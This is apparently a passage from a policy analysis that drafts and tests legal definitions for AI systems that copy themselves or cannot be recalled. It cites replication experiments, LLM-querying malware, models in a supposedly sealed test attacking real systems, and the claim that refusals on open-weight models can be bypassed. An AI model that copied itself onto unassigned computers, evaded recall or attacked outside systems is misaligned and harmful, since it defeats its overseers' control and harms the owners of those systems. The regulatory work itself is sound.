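Whether the capability draft covers sub-agents depends on what "copy" means. A sub-agent may have the same model, software and permissions as the agent that started it, and may run on a different server in the provider's data centre. On a literal reading, it is a working copy on another computer. But a court could find that it is not a copy, because both agents send requests to the same hosted model and nobody has copied the weights.

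"Supervision" is hard to apply to the cloud service. The owner set the rules for adding copies and pays for them, but does not approve each one. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), adds a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting copies down to free resources. An agent that restores them might be keeping a website running or resisting its owner's decision, and the word "supervision" does not distinguish between the two. Asking whether the copies stay on machines the owner provided would help more.

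None of the three drafts clearly covers or excludes the malware, and the doubt comes from a different term in each. PROMPTFLUX copies its own script but not Gemini, so the capability draft covers it only if the script alone counts as "itself". The process draft covers it only if a program is "built on" a model that it contacts over the internet. Whether the effect draft covers it depends on how "could" is read, because Google found that some features were unfinished and that the program had not shown it could break into a victim's network or device.

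Whether such malware should be covered, given the restriction's aim, could also change. According to Google, Russian military hackers used another program, PROMPTSTEAL, that queried an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's service. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google's team is closely watching this reliance on an open model. Hugging Face can refuse the requests, but the same model can run elsewhere. Malware that copied itself and could always find another host for its model would belong in the class.

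The entry for the public open-weight model depends on what "can" means in the definition. The model failed all 25 attempts, but a true success rate of up to about 11% remains plausible. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a successor with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 4 of 31 attempts, so the earlier model's size probably did not cause its failures.

Critics also argue that replication tests overstate what models can do. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with small models on cheap household devices. In one experiment, an AI worm had to spread across eight simulated devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the larger GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete every step, reaching all eight devices in four of five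 trials. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' software had launched the AI programs, that the prompts told them to spread and that the target machines required no login.

The objection about prompts is weak against a definition that covers copying on request. The missing logins are a stronger objection, because a model that can enter an unlocked machine may fail to enter a locked one, and the capability draft does not specify which kind of "another computer" counts. If the testing software starts each copy, one could also argue that the AI system did not make the copy.

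The word "could" in the effect draft means it covers even the hosted model without tools, since a thief might steal the weights and use them for an attack. That reading is strained but hard to rule out. Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and need a data centre to run, which would make stolen weights less useful, but the damage would still be possible.

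### A combined draft

A fourth draft can use all three kinds of test if each is used for a different purpose. Capability determines which systems the restriction covers, a fact about training shifts the burden of proof, and the expected harm determines whether the developer gets a licence.

> A covered system is an AI system that can set up working copies on computers that nobody assigned to it, without a person approving each copy, if (a) those copies can set up further copies in the same way, and (b) the copies would keep working after every company hosting the system or its model had cut them off. A system "can" do this if a skilled user could make it do so with freely available software and fine-tuning that costs less than $10,000. The regulator presumes that a system is covered if anyone trained it to copy itself to other computers, unless tests show that it cannot. Releasing a system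 means giving it or its weights to anyone else, or running it with any connection to an outside network, even one that the person running it does not know about. The regulator must license a release unless it would create a substantial risk of serious damage.

The word "assigned" excludes the sub-agents and the cloud service, because both stay on computers that somebody provided for them. The draft still covers an agent that rents its own servers. Condition (b) excludes PROMPTFLUX and gives a second reason to exclude the hosted systems. The draft has no compute threshold, so it covers the derivative and the laboratory worm even though both use small models.

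The definition of release allows experiments without a licence only if they are actually sealed. In tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An exemption for researchers who believe that their network is sealed would have covered these tests.

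Guan and colleagues isolated their network with the software that ran the virtual machines and checked the setup at launch, so they would need no licence. Air and colleagues also ran most of their tests on an isolated network, but in one experiment an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B copied itself along a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, completing three steps in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Because the machines had public internet addresses, the experiment counts as a release under the combined draft, even though the researchers chose every target and stopped the chain themselves. Requiring a licence for it seems reasonable.

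The combined draft covers every system it should among the eight cases, but it also wrongly covers the public open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. As published, this model cannot copy itself. However, a skilled user could turn it into the derivative for less than $10,000, and the draft treats the derivative's ability to copy itself as an ability of the original.

Deleting the reference to fine-tuning would correct the error but seriously weaken the law, which would then apply only to the person who made the derivative. That person might be anonymous, and the original weights would already be public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that the company could not revoke access at that point. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study prepared for the same release, calls it a "key flaw" that earlier evaluations examined only the released version. Sanders and Casar also cover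 modified systems, but a price limit is easier to apply than their word "easily". The limit would also cover more systems over time as fine-tuning gets cheaper.

The combined draft has other weaknesses that the eight cases do not reveal:

- Malware that spreads its requests over thousands of stolen accounts falls outside condition (b), even if the providers could never find all the accounts in practice.
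- A developer could argue that testers always assign the target computers. Air's team gave its agent the name of each target, so the law should say that a simulated victim counts as an unassigned computer.
- One person could publish agent software and another a model, when neither can spread without the other. The draft makes the model a covered system once the software is freely available, but its publisher may have released it before that.

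It also lacks a pass mark, and a model's score depends heavily on which runs are counted. A larger model in Air's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, produced a working copy in 9 of 124 runs, or 7%. Leaving out the 77 runs in which it refused raises the rate to 19%, which is the better figure for open-weight models because users can get past refusals.

Later copies may also perform differently from the first. The same model's success rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, against different targets. If each copy had only one attempt, a three-step chain would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. In Anthropic's tests of small models, however, success at setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones when copies left notes for their successors, according to Nolan. A regulator should therefore test several generations before deciding whether condition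 (a) holds.

### Changing the aim to anything that cannot be recalled

The legislature might instead want to cover any AI system that cannot be recalled, whether or not it spreads on its own. The draft definitions would stay the same, but whether the system should be covered would change in three of the eight cases.

| Case | Original aim | Combined draft | New aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model without tools | No | No | No |
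| Hosted agent with sub-agents | No | No | No |
| Cloud service that adds copies | No | No | No |
| Conventional worm | No | No | Yes |
| Malware that queries a hosted model | No | No | Yes |
| Public open-weight model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned derivative | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worm in a sealed experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conventional worm's classification changes because the new aim does not mention AI. Deleting an infected package from the public registry does not remove saved copies, so CISA advised organisations to search their own stores for them. The malware's classification changes because Google cannot delete a script from a stranger's removable drive, even though it can cut off access to Gemini. The open-weight model's classification changes because its inability to spread no longer matters.

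Under the new aim, the capability draft wrongly covers two cases and misses two, so its errors rise from three to four. The effect draft's errors fall from four to three, because it is now correct to cover the open-weight model and the malware. A reviewer would need to know the aim to say which of these two drafts is better. The combined draft's one earlier error is now a correct answer, but the draft now misses the conventional worm and the malware.

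The two aims may soon lead to similar results for open-weight models. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but at one doubling every three days a single copy would still become a million in about two months. If the forecast is roughly right, more and more open-weight models will meet the combined draft without any fine-tuning. Legislators who want to restrict self-propagating systems but otherwise protect open weights will then have to rely on the licensing test, or accept that their law restricts many of the models they meant to protect.

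### A checklist for someone else's draft

Schuett separates what a law covers from whom it binds and where and when it applies. His six requirements are a good general standard for defining what a law covers. The narrower questions below apply to drafts about AI systems that can spread on their own or cannot be recalled.

1. Does the stated aim concern spreading, difficulty of recall, or both, and does the definition require the same?
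2. Does "system" mean the weights, the software around them, or the two together? Who is responsible if different people publish them?
3. What counts as a copy, and does the copy have to be able to make another?
4. How much may a person choose, approve or pay for before the system no longer counts as copying itself?
5. Does "can" include what the system could do after fine-tuning, with better software or without its refusals?
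6. Who runs the tests, and how many failures show that a system is outside the class?
7. Does the duty begin early enough to matter, before publication or the first connection to an outside network?
8. Does an exemption for research require the network to be sealed, or only that the researchers believe it is?
9. What happens if one condition is deleted? If no test case changes, either the condition is unnecessary or the set of cases is too small.
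10. What does the draft do with a harmless program that copies itself, and with a dangerous one that nobody designed to spread?
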